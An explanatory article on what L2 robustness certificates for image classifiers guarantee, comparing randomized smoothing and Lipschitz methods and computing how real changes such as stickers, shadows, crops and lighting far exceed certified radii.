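# What L2 robustness certificates do not cover: stickers, patches, crops and lighting

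## What does an L2 certificate promise?

An L2 robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about how an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture a label from a fixed list, treats one particular picture. It guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every other picture within a stated distance of that one. Researchers developed such proofs after they found that classifiers with excellent results on ordinary photographs could fail on photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice. A sticker on a road sign, a crop or a change of light usually alters a picture by far more than the stated distance, although a person still sees the same object.

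A classifier receives a picture as an array of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in this research, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full intensity). The classifier scores every label on its list and returns the one with the highest score. ImageNet, the benchmark used for most of the figures below, has 1,000 labels, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

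### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits two groups with discovering them. Biggio and colleagues framed the search for a harmful change as a minimisation problem and used this method to evade several kinds of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". An attacker who can inspect a network can compute which small pixel changes raise the score of a wrong label fastest, and then apply them.

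The standard defence, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It helps, but a failed attack does not show that a better one would fail too. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands existing attacks, then stronger or better-tuned ones weaken it. A certificate is meant to avoid this pattern by covering every attack within some limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

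The limit comes from a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge and aim. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that work in the field mainly assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or a particular one. They can change every pixel, but the overall size of the change must stay under a set limit. Three measures of this size are common: the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the largest single change (the L∞ norm), and Euclidean distance (the L2 norm).

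### The L2 norm and the L2 ball

Suppose a picture has three pixels, with grey values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, and an attacker changes them to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70. The changes are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Their squares are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.09. The L2 distance between the two pictures is the square root of that sum, 0.3. If the attacker had instead changed one pixel by 0.5, the distance would have been 0.5, because a change concentrated in one pixel gives a larger L2 distance than the same total change spread over several.

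The calculation for a full-size image is the same with 150,528 terms in the sum. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of the scale: a distance of 1 is enough to move one value across its whole range, or 100 values by about a tenth of the range, or 1,000 values by about 3%. Small as that is, an unprotected classifier cannot withstand it. At half that distance modern classifiers often have an accuracy near zero under attack, according to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

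An L2 certificate for a classifier f, an image x and a radius R is a proof of the following statement:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ R

The double bars stand for the L2 norm. The arrays x′ that meet the condition form the L2 ball of radius R around x, and R is the certified radius. Testing can't establish the statement because the ball contains too many arrays to try. The proof covers all of them, so the attacker's knowledge and skill make no difference inside the ball. The only part of the threat model that still matters is the limit on the size of the change. The certificate guarantees nothing outside the ball, where the label may change just beyond R or stay the same at ten times that distance.

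Finding the largest true R is hard. For common network types, deciding exactly whether the statement holds is NP-complete, so in practice the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues found that exact methods scaled only to small images, such as the 32-by-32-pixel pictures in CIFAR-10. Practical methods compute a radius that is safe but may be too small, and they may fail to certify an image that is in fact robust. The L2 certificates currently used on ImageNet come from two such methods, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds.

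### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any "base" classifier into a smoothed classifier that is easier to reason about. It adds random noise to every value in a copy of the image, drawing each amount independently from a bell curve (Gaussian) with standard deviation σ (sigma), the noise level. The base classifier labels the noisy copy. After many repetitions with fresh noise, the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier; the base classifier remains as fragile as before.

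To certify an image, the procedure first takes a small pilot vote, typically of 100 noisy copies, to pick the leading label, A. It then draws a much larger batch, usually 10,000 to 100,000 copies, and counts how many receive label A. A count is only an estimate of the true probability of A under the noise, so a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, converts it into a figure pA that the true probability exceeds with high confidence, usually 99.9%. If pA is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it reports a radius. With pB as an upper limit on the probability of any other label, Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed label cannot change within

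R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 because 99% of the curve lies below 2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the difference between the two Φ⁻¹ values is 4.65, and R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16. Most implementations use 1 − pA as the upper bound on pB instead of estimating pB separately, which shortens the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

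The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. One cloud consists of noisy copies of the original image x. The other has the same shape but is centered on x + δ, the image after an attacker changes it by δ (delta). The noise is much larger than the attack. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a full-size image lies about 194 units from the original, while the attack in the worked case moves the image by at most 1.16. The clouds therefore overlap heavily, so the base classifier's answers on one limit what its answers on the other can be.

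How badly could the vote go after the move? Cohen and colleagues consider every possible base classifier that gives label A to at least a share pA of the original cloud, and look for the one that gives it to the smallest share of the shifted cloud. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best possible statistical test, identifies it. The worst case is a classifier that cuts the space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the side away from the altered image. For this classifier the share of votes for A after the move is

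Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

and any real base classifier does at least as well. In the worked case a change of size 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes, a change of size 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%, and at 1.16 the guarantee reaches 50% and runs out. The bound needs no information about the network. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, it depends only on the original vote share and the size of the change, whatever the architecture and whatever the picture.

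Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound cannot be improved. For every change larger than R, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose smoothed label flips. The region that Gaussian smoothing can certify from the vote shares alone is therefore exactly an L2 ball, and no proof based only on those shares can extend it in the direction of, say, a rotation. A wider guarantee needs a different kind of noise or more knowledge of the classifier.

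### The ceiling on the radius, and the cost

The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. Suppose that all n copies of an image receive the same label. The true probability of that label could still be slightly below 1, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on it is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error, 0.001 for 99.9% confidence. With n = 100,000 the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8. No image, however easy, can therefore receive a radius above 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 copies the maximum drops to 3.2σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) ran an existing smoothing method at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 copies, which made the maximum radius 1.6. The method certified 34.8% of the ImageNet test images at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2.0. Extra copies raise the maximum very slowly, and reaching 5σ would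 take about 24 million unanimous votes for each image.

More noise raises the ceiling much faster, but it also degrades the image. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Carlini and colleagues found an easier method. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and gave the cleaned copy to an ordinary high-accuracy classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 250 ImageNet images with a classifier that scores 88.6% on clean images. Its accuracy on unattacked images was still only 69.6% at σ = 1.0 and 46.8% at σ = 2.0.

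Smoothing is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated noisy runs with a formula for how noise spreads through the network, and reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. But the formula approximates the distribution of votes, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

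### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the list of scores, taken as a vector, by more than L × d. The certificate then needs only one more number, the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest:

R = margin / (L × √2)

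The √2 appears because the two leading scores can move towards each other at the same time. If the score vector moves by L × d in total, the gap closes fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. Each then moves by L × d/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 × L × d. For a network with L = 1 and leading scores of 3.1 and 2.4, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Computing this radius takes only one run of the classifier and involves no sampling error.

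L is hard to bound tightly. An upper limit is easy to get, because the constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, and the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. But this product can be far too high. Twenty layers that each stretch some input by a factor of 2 give a limit of about a million, even if no single input is stretched by the full factor at every layer, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. Designers therefore build networks whose layers cannot stretch any input, and train them to produce large margins.

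*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest such network to date, with two billion parameters. Its linear layers are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve distances. The network mixes information between neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting some channels one step sideways, up or down, which also preserves distances. Its nonlinear step takes absolute values, which never increases them. The constant of the whole network is therefore at most 1, at any depth.

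Proofs of this kind usually assume exact arithmetic, and rounding has made some certifiers unsound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) documents an earlier program that computed a Lipschitz bound of zero for a network with tiny weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) obtained false certificates from a formally verified certifier by tampering with a network's weights, but found none in a search of ordinarily trained networks at standard radii.

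Randomized smoothing also produces a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives a certain label to a noisy copy of x. In 2019 Levine and colleagues and Salman and colleagues showed that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most d/σ when the image moves by a distance d. Cohen and colleagues note that this result implies their theorem. When the image moves by d, Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by at most d/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by at most d/σ, so label A stays ahead as long as 2d/σ is smaller than the initial gap between the two values. Solving for d gives the smoothing radius. This calculation has a factor of 2 where the Lipschitz formula has √2, because the limit applies to each value separately and not to the whole vector of scores.

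The two methods differ mainly in where the bound comes from. Smoothing obtains it by adding noise to the input, which works with any classifier but takes thousands of runs and carries a small chance of error. A Lipschitz network has the bound built into its weights, which severely restricts the choice of network. Hu and colleagues argue that an error rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unfit for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. The second point is weaker for clear-cut images. With 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Their objection to the amount of computation is harder to answer, and they observe that it has limited most evaluations of smoothing to 1,000 test images or fewer.

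### How many images current methods certify

The usual measure is certified accuracy at a stated radius, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the method proves a radius at least that large. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

*LipNeXt* has the best ImageNet results among methods that use Lipschitz bounds. It certifies 22.4% of images at radius 1, up from 14.2% for the best earlier network in the comparison, and 41.2% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14). These figures come from two separately trained models, one for each radius, with clean accuracies of 41.0% and 57.0% respectively. Clean accuracy is lower at radius 1 because the network must keep larger margins.

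Smoothing achieves far higher certified accuracy. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71.1% and 54.3%, on 1,000 test images, by adding a diffusion denoiser. Later that year *DensePure*, which cleans each noisy copy several times and takes a vote among the results, reported 77.8% and 67.0%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and obtained 74% and 64%. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to set the noise level for each image, so one system can handle both small and large radii.

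| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| *DensePure*, 2022 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 (Lipschitz) | – | 22.4 | – | – |

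The smoothing results in the table are too uncertain to rank the methods precisely. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested on only 100 ImageNet images, so chance alone could shift their 74% by about nine points either way. The method of Carlini and colleagues, with the same denoiser, the same classifier and σ = 0.5, scores 54.3% at radius 1 in their own paper, 59.8% in *DensePure* and 52.4% in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. That seven-point spread is as large as many of the improvements that newer papers report over the method. The table does support the broader conclusions that smoothing can certify roughly three quarters of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and about two thirds at radius 1, and that the 2025 results have not clearly overtaken those of 2022. The Lipschitz figure at radius 1 is about a third of the best smoothing figure, but the Lipschitz guarantee is deterministic and needs only a single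 run of the network.

### Arrays and labels

Each of these percentages counts proofs about distances between input arrays. Two photographs of the same stop sign taken a second apart are different arrays, and a certificate for one covers the other only if the L2 distance between them is within R. Real changes to a scene usually make that distance much larger than R. The distance also depends on how software scales the pixel values. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model that expects values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance compared with the usual scale from 0 to 1, so they had to halve their radii to report them on the usual scale. A radius of 0.5 therefore has a definite meaning only if the pixel scale is known. The same radius also permits a much smaller average change per pixel in a large image than in a small one.

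The other condition is that the proof shows only that the predicted label stays the same. It compares f(x′) with f(x) and doesn't use the true label, so a classifier that confidently mistakes a bus for a truck can receive a large certified radius for "truck". Certified accuracy excludes such errors by checking predictions against the labels people gave the test images, but images from a camera in use have no such labels.

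## How large are real-world changes when measured in L2?

The L2 distance between two pictures of the same size depends on how many values they contain and on the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the square root of the average squared change per value. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is 388, so

L2 distance = 388 × RMS change

If every value changes by the same amount, the RMS change is that amount. If only a share *a* of the picture changes, with an RMS change of *r* inside the altered region, the L2 distance is 388 × √a × r. The largest possible distance, from an all-black picture to an all-white one, is 388. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that two ordinary ImageNet photographs of different things are typically about 130 apart.

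A certified radius of 1 therefore covers a uniform brightness change of at most 1/388, or 0.0026. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change they can record is one grey level, or 0.0039. Brightening a whole stored picture by one grey level has an L2 size of 1.52, which exceeds that radius. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, for an L2 size of √3, or 1.73. A radius of 2, which the best smoothing method reaches on about 42% of ImageNet images, covers this change to one pixel but not to two.

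### Worked distances

| Change | Assumptions | Calculation | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image one grey level brighter | Every value rises by 1/255 | 388 × 0.0039 | 1.52 |
| One pixel from black to white | All three colour values rise by 1 | √3 | 1.73 |
| Image shifted sideways by one pixel | Neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05 RMS | 388 × 0.05 | 19.4 |
| Sticker | Covers 2% of the image; RMS change of 0.5 under it | 388 × √0.02 × 0.5 | 27.4 |
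| Brightness up by 0.1 | Every value rises by 0.1; none hits the limit of 1 | 388 × 0.1 | 38.8 |
| Shadow | Covers a quarter of the image; halves values whose RMS was 0.5 | 388 × √0.25 × 0.25 | 48.5 |

The sticker in this table is about 32 pixels square, and the brightness change is about 25 grey levels, roughly the effect of a small exposure adjustment on a photograph. Both are easy to see, but people can still recognise a car or a dog. All four everyday changes in the table are at least 19 times as large in L2 as a radius of 1.

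Reasonable changes to the assumptions don't close the gap. If a fifth of the values were already at full intensity, the brightness change would still measure 34.7. Shrinking the sticker reduces the distance slowly, because the distance falls only with the square root of the area. A sticker of 7 by 7 pixels, with a twentieth of the original area, still measures about 6.

A certificate with an L2 radius of 1 covers only very small versions of these changes. The sticker could cover at most one pixel, assuming an RMS change of 0.5. The shadow could darken its quarter of the picture by at most about 1%. The picture could shift by at most about a twentieth of a pixel, if software computes the shift by blending each pixel with its neighbour. The picture from a camera on a moving vehicle shifts by more than that between two frames.

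### Checks against real photographs

The brightness and sticker distances follow directly from the size of change chosen. The shift and shadow distances also depend on what photographs look like, so the assumptions behind them need checking.

A shift replaces each pixel with its neighbour, so the L2 distance it produces depends on how much neighbours differ. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a model by Ruderman that sorts pairs of pixels into those on the same object and those on different objects. Pixels on the same object are closely similar, while pixels on either side of a border are unrelated. Suppose that 1% of neighbouring pairs straddle a border and differ by 0.4 RMS, and the other 99% differ by 0.03. The overall RMS difference is √(0.01 × 0.16 + 0.99 × 0.0009), or 0.05, which is the value in the table. Nearly two thirds of the squared distance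 comes from the 1% of pairs at borders. The same shift will therefore produce a larger L2 distance in a sharp, cluttered street scene than in a blurred picture of the sky.

In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) slightly shifted, rotated and rescaled a grey photograph of Einstein and reported the average squared change on the 0-to-255 scale. The shift to the right gave 871, which corresponds to an RMS change of 0.116, or an L2 distance of 45 for a 224-by-224 colour image. The rotations come to about 37 and the rescaling to 40. Wang and Bovik judged the visible loss of quality negligible in these pictures. They do not give the length of the shift, so the figure of 45 can't confirm the change of 0.05 assumed for a one-pixel shift, but it does show that small movements can produce L2 distances in the tens. Even if neighbouring pixels differed by only 0.01 rather than 0.05, a one-pixel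 shift would still measure 3.9, nearly twice the largest radius with reported results for the methods in the earlier comparison.

A crop acts like a shift whose length varies across the image. Enlarging the central 200 by 200 pixels to 224 by 224 leaves the centre in place and moves pixels at the edges by about 12 positions. More than 99% of the picture moves by over one pixel. The farther a pixel moves, the more likely it is to land on a different object, so such a crop will normally produce a larger L2 change than the one-pixel shift.

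*Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured 400 photographs from a shadow-research collection and found that shadowed areas had, on average, 0.43 times the lightness of the areas outside the shadow. Lightness is a different scale from pixel value, but for mid-grey surfaces the two shrink by nearly the same factor. Using 0.43 instead of one half raises the L2 distance from 48.5 to about 55. Some of the difference in lightness may come from darker surfaces, because the measurement compares different parts of a photograph rather than the same surface with and without a shadow. Zhong and colleagues note that the factor varies widely, and they tested values from 0.2 to 0.7. A faint shadow, with a factor of 0.7, still produces a distance of 29.

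### Certifying a larger radius

To cover the brightness change, a certificate would need an L2 radius of at least 38.8. Randomized smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ from 100,000 unanimous votes, so σ would have to be about 10. If the leading label took 99% of the votes, σ would have to be nearly 17.

Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 10 typically changes each value by ten times the difference between black and white. Averaging each 20-by-20 block of pixels cuts the noise by a factor of 20, to 0.5. That is still half the full range, and the picture is reduced to 11 by 11 blocks. A good denoiser uses more knowledge of photographs than averaging does, but the diffusion-based method that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested had already fallen to 46.8% accuracy at σ = 2. Using 24 million votes per image would lower the necessary σ only to 7.8.

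A Lipschitz network avoids the noise but needs a large margin between its two highest scores. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, certifying a radius of 38.8 requires a margin of 55. The network of Hu and colleagues correctly classifies 22.4% of ImageNet images with a margin of at least 1.41, which is enough for a radius of 1.

Better methods may raise these figures, but only up to a limit. If two photographs are 130 apart, one labelled "dog" and the other "bird", they can't both have certified radii above 65, because their balls would overlap and any picture in the overlap would have to receive both labels. This limit allows a radius of 38.8 for a typical pair, but not for pairs that are close enough together. Gaziv and colleagues showed how to construct pictures with different contents that are much closer than 130.

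The researchers started from photographs of animals in nine broad categories, such as dogs, frogs and insects. An algorithm searched for the change, up to a fixed L2 distance, that would do most to move a neural network away from the right answer. The network had been adversarially trained, which makes its errors more like human ones. People recruited online saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories. At a distance of 30, about 90% of their answers did not match the original photograph. When the algorithm aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

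Display times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the short display does not seem to explain the errors. The size of the changes does not explain them either, since people tolerated random changes up to an L2 distance of about 30 and were hardly affected by changes designed with an ordinary network. The guided changes misled people because they added features of another animal to the picture. A classifier that agreed with people on both the original and the altered pictures therefore could not have a certified radius of 30 on most of these photographs.

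The same kind of change can also help people classify images. In *L-WISE* (2024), a network guided changes towards the correct category, and people's accuracy rose as the permitted L2 distance grew. Conventional adjustments to lighting and contrast had no such effect. L2 distance is therefore a poor guide to how a change affects an image's contents unless the direction of the change is also known.

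### A harmless change can be larger than a harmful one

Suppose someone paints over part of the 3 on a speed limit sign so that it reads 80 instead of 30. If the paint covers 1% of a close-up picture of the sign and changes the pixel values there by 0.8, the L2 distance from the original picture is 388 × √0.01 × 0.8, or about 31. Brightening the original picture by 0.1 produces a larger distance, 38.8, even though the sign still reads 30.

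A useful guarantee would cover the brighter picture and exclude the repainted one, because the right answer for the repainted sign is 80. No L2 ball around the original can do this. A ball of radius 38.8 includes both pictures, so a valid certificate would prove that the classifier reads "30" on a sign that says 80. A radius below 31 excludes the repainted sign but also the brighter picture. Better certification methods can't solve this problem if they still certify an L2 ball.

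The argument depends on the sizes of the two changes. A brightness change of 0.05 measures 19.4, so a radius of 25 would include it but exclude the repainted 3. A repaint that covers a share *a* of the picture and changes values by *c* is smaller in L2 than a brightness change of *b* whenever *c* × √*a* is less than *b*. This condition is easy to meet when the sign is far from the camera. If the sign is a tenth as wide in the frame, the paint covers 0.01% of the picture and the repaint measures only 3.1. Any brightness change above 0.008, or about two grey levels, is then larger in L2 than a repaint that turns 30 into 80.

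*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this argument. It describes a classifier as too sensitive if its answer changes when an image's contents stay the same, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the contents change. Most research on adversarial examples concerns excessive sensitivity. For each image, there is a smallest change that alters the true label. Certifying a radius smaller than this leaves some harmless changes uncovered, while certifying a larger one forces the classifier to mislabel at least one image.

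In Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet photographs, a change with an L2 distance of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one of 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise of the same L2 size leaves both animals clearly recognisable. Both replacements are smaller in L2 than the brightness change and the shadow in the table, even though they replace the whole subject of the photograph. Tramèr and colleagues add that the problem will arise in any dataset with small objects, because a small L2 change is enough to cover one up.

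The researchers also tested whether certified models are too invariant, using MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their model was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4, which is an L∞ limit, not an L2 one. An automated method moved each of 100 digits towards a similar-looking digit of another class, always within the limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

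| Altered digits, each pixel changed by at most 0.4 | People agreed on a new label | Model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made automatically | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The model still gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered digits, as expected from the proof, but many of the pictures now showed a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but conclude that the model doesn't have the 87% accuracy under attack that the proof appears to guarantee.

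The experiment transfers only partly to L2 certificates for photographs. A change of 0.4 per pixel is large on images that are mostly black and white strokes, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only task on which models had become robust to changes that large. Current L2 certificates on ImageNet are far too small to cause the same failure with objects of ordinary size, since an attacker could change only about two pixels by 0.8 within a radius of 2. The findings do matter for the proposal to enlarge the radius, because a certificate large enough to cover a change in lighting would also cover replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple.

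A different measure of distance would avoid the dilemma only if it placed every picture with the same true label closer to the original than any picture with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could classify every new picture without error by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving the picture the label of the nearest example. Even Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), who defend this kind of certificate in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, hold that similarity of meaning cannot be formalised.

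### What L2 leaves out

Studies of human perception show the same mismatch without relying on a classifier. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed that two pictures can look alike even when the L2 distance between them is large. Slight rotations and shifts of 32-by-32-pixel images produced distances of at least 15.83, out of a maximum of 55.4 at that size, and the pictures still looked much the same.

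To test whether a small L2 distance is enough to make two images look similar to people, researchers altered 100 small photographs in two ways, each by an L2 distance of 6. One version preserved the local patterns of light and dark as far as possible and the other disrupted them. People labelled 93% of the unaltered pictures correctly, 89% of those with preserved patterns and 57% of those with disrupted patterns. Because the L2 distance was the same in both altered sets, it can't explain the 32-point difference between them. The exact percentages may not carry over to full-size photographs, which are easier to recognise than these thumbnails. On a 224-by-224 image, the same RMS change would have an L2 size of 42, close to that of the brightness change in the table.

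Different kinds of change also become noticeable at very different L2 distances. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had 42 participants increase a change step by step until they could just see it. On a photograph of a macaw, a pattern computed by an attack algorithm became visible at a median L2 distance of 4.1, while a change that moved every value towards mid-grey by an equal amount became visible only at 17.3. These are thresholds for noticing any difference, which is a much stricter test than recognising the bird. In the same study, people noticed changes around a cat's eyes at a median of 37 grey levels, and changes to the same number of red values scattered over the picture at 62.

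L2 squares each change separately and adds the results, so it does not depend on where in the picture the changes occur. Shuffling the pixels of two pictures in the same way would make both unrecognisable but leave the distance between them exactly the same. Wang and Bovik list this independence from position among the assumptions behind squared error. L2 also does not account for how a change relates to the underlying picture, whether values rise or fall, or which parts of the picture matter to the viewer.

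One of their demonstrations compares two changes that have the same L2 size but different directions. They added 20 grey levels to every pixel of a photograph, which made it slightly brighter. For a second version, they raised or lowered each pixel by 20 levels at random, which covered the picture in grain. On a 224-by-224 colour image, both versions are at a distance of about 30 from the original. The brighter version keeps the edges and textures that define objects because all the pixels change together. In the grainy version, neighbouring pixels change independently, so the fine texture disappears.

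In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 overview of the field, Goodfellow compared unaltered handwritten digits and found that some pairs from different classes were closer in L2 distance than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. One such pair, a 7 and a 9, was 3.21 apart.

Most everyday changes alter many pixels at once because they have a single physical cause. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, point out that changes in rotation or brightness produce large distances but depend on very few parameters. A rotation or a uniform brightness change takes one parameter, a shift takes two, and a rectangular crop takes four.

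Brightness changes between −0.1 and +0.1 all lie on a straight line through the original image, extending an L2 distance of 38.8 on either side. An L2 ball large enough to contain that line also contains changes of the same size in every other direction, including those that turn one digit into another or replace a bird with a fruit. Rotations lie on a curve, so they too can be described by one varying number. A guarantee for brightness or rotation alone has to cover only that number, which is why certification methods for lighting and rotation randomise the exposure or the angle instead of adding independent noise to each pixel.

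## Can an altered image carry a valid certificate?

An altered image can carry a valid certificate, because a certification program computes its ball around the image it receives, whether or not someone has altered the scene. Suppose that stickers on a stop sign make a classifier read it as a speed limit. The camera never records the clean sign, so the program makes its noisy copies from the altered picture, or measures its margin there. If nearly all the noisy copies are also classified as "speed limit", the program issues a certificate with a large radius. The label is wrong, but the proof is sound, because every picture within that radius of the altered one does get the label "speed limit".

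A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Proving correctness would require access to the true label while the system is running, and Brau and colleagues think no current approach is close to providing that.

In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) ran the standard smoothing certificate around adversarial images and used its radius to measure how strong each attack was. They also used existing verification software to prove that whole regions contained only adversarial examples. One such region, for a CIFAR-10 network, held about 10^573 different images.

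### Labelled test images and images in use

Certification means something different before a system goes into use than after. With test data, the tester knows each image's true label and that nobody has altered the image. Mangal and colleagues prove that if certified accuracy is measured on test images typical of those the system will receive, no attacker who stays within the radius can push accuracy below it. The proof requires that images with different true labels lie at least twice the radius apart and that no change within the radius alters the true label. The MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew broke the second requirement.

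At inference time, when the system is in use, nobody supplies a true label and the image may already be an altered one. A typical system returns its answer if the certificate reaches a required radius, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. Let z be the image received and x the image the camera would have recorded without the attack. A certificate of radius R around z proves that

if ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ R, then f(z) = f(x)

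The program has no copy of x, so it cannot check the condition or tell whether f(x) was the right label to begin with. Mangal and colleagues conclude that a certified input is not an adversarial example, but their proof assumes that the attacker's changes stay within R, and they count an input as adversarial only if its label differs from that of the original. The sticker in the earlier table changes the image by an L2 distance of 27.4, far more than the proof allows when R is 1.

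The ball around z works as a check because L2 distance is the same in both directions, so if z is within R of x, then x is within R of z. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls the set of possible originals the inverse ball. For some other attacks, this set has a different shape from the set of inputs the attacker can produce. If an attacker inserts words into a text, for example, the defender has to consider deletions.

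Inference-time certification also has to be fast, and Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the certification step, normally 1,950 runs of the network, with a single run. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, 56% of images passed this faster check, against 70% for full smoothing. However, its guarantee applies only on average. An attack may still flip the label of some inputs that pass, up to a share of all inputs chosen by the designer (5% in this test). The guarantee does not cover changes larger than 0.14.

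### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, first showed that an attacker can obtain certificates for wrong labels, and called these certificates "spoofed". A spoofed certificate is formally valid, unlike a false certificate. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a classifier that exploits rounding errors to obtain false certificates. It reached 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Correcting the arithmetic solves that problem with almost no loss of speed, but it does not prevent spoofing, because the proof behind a spoofed certificate contains no error.

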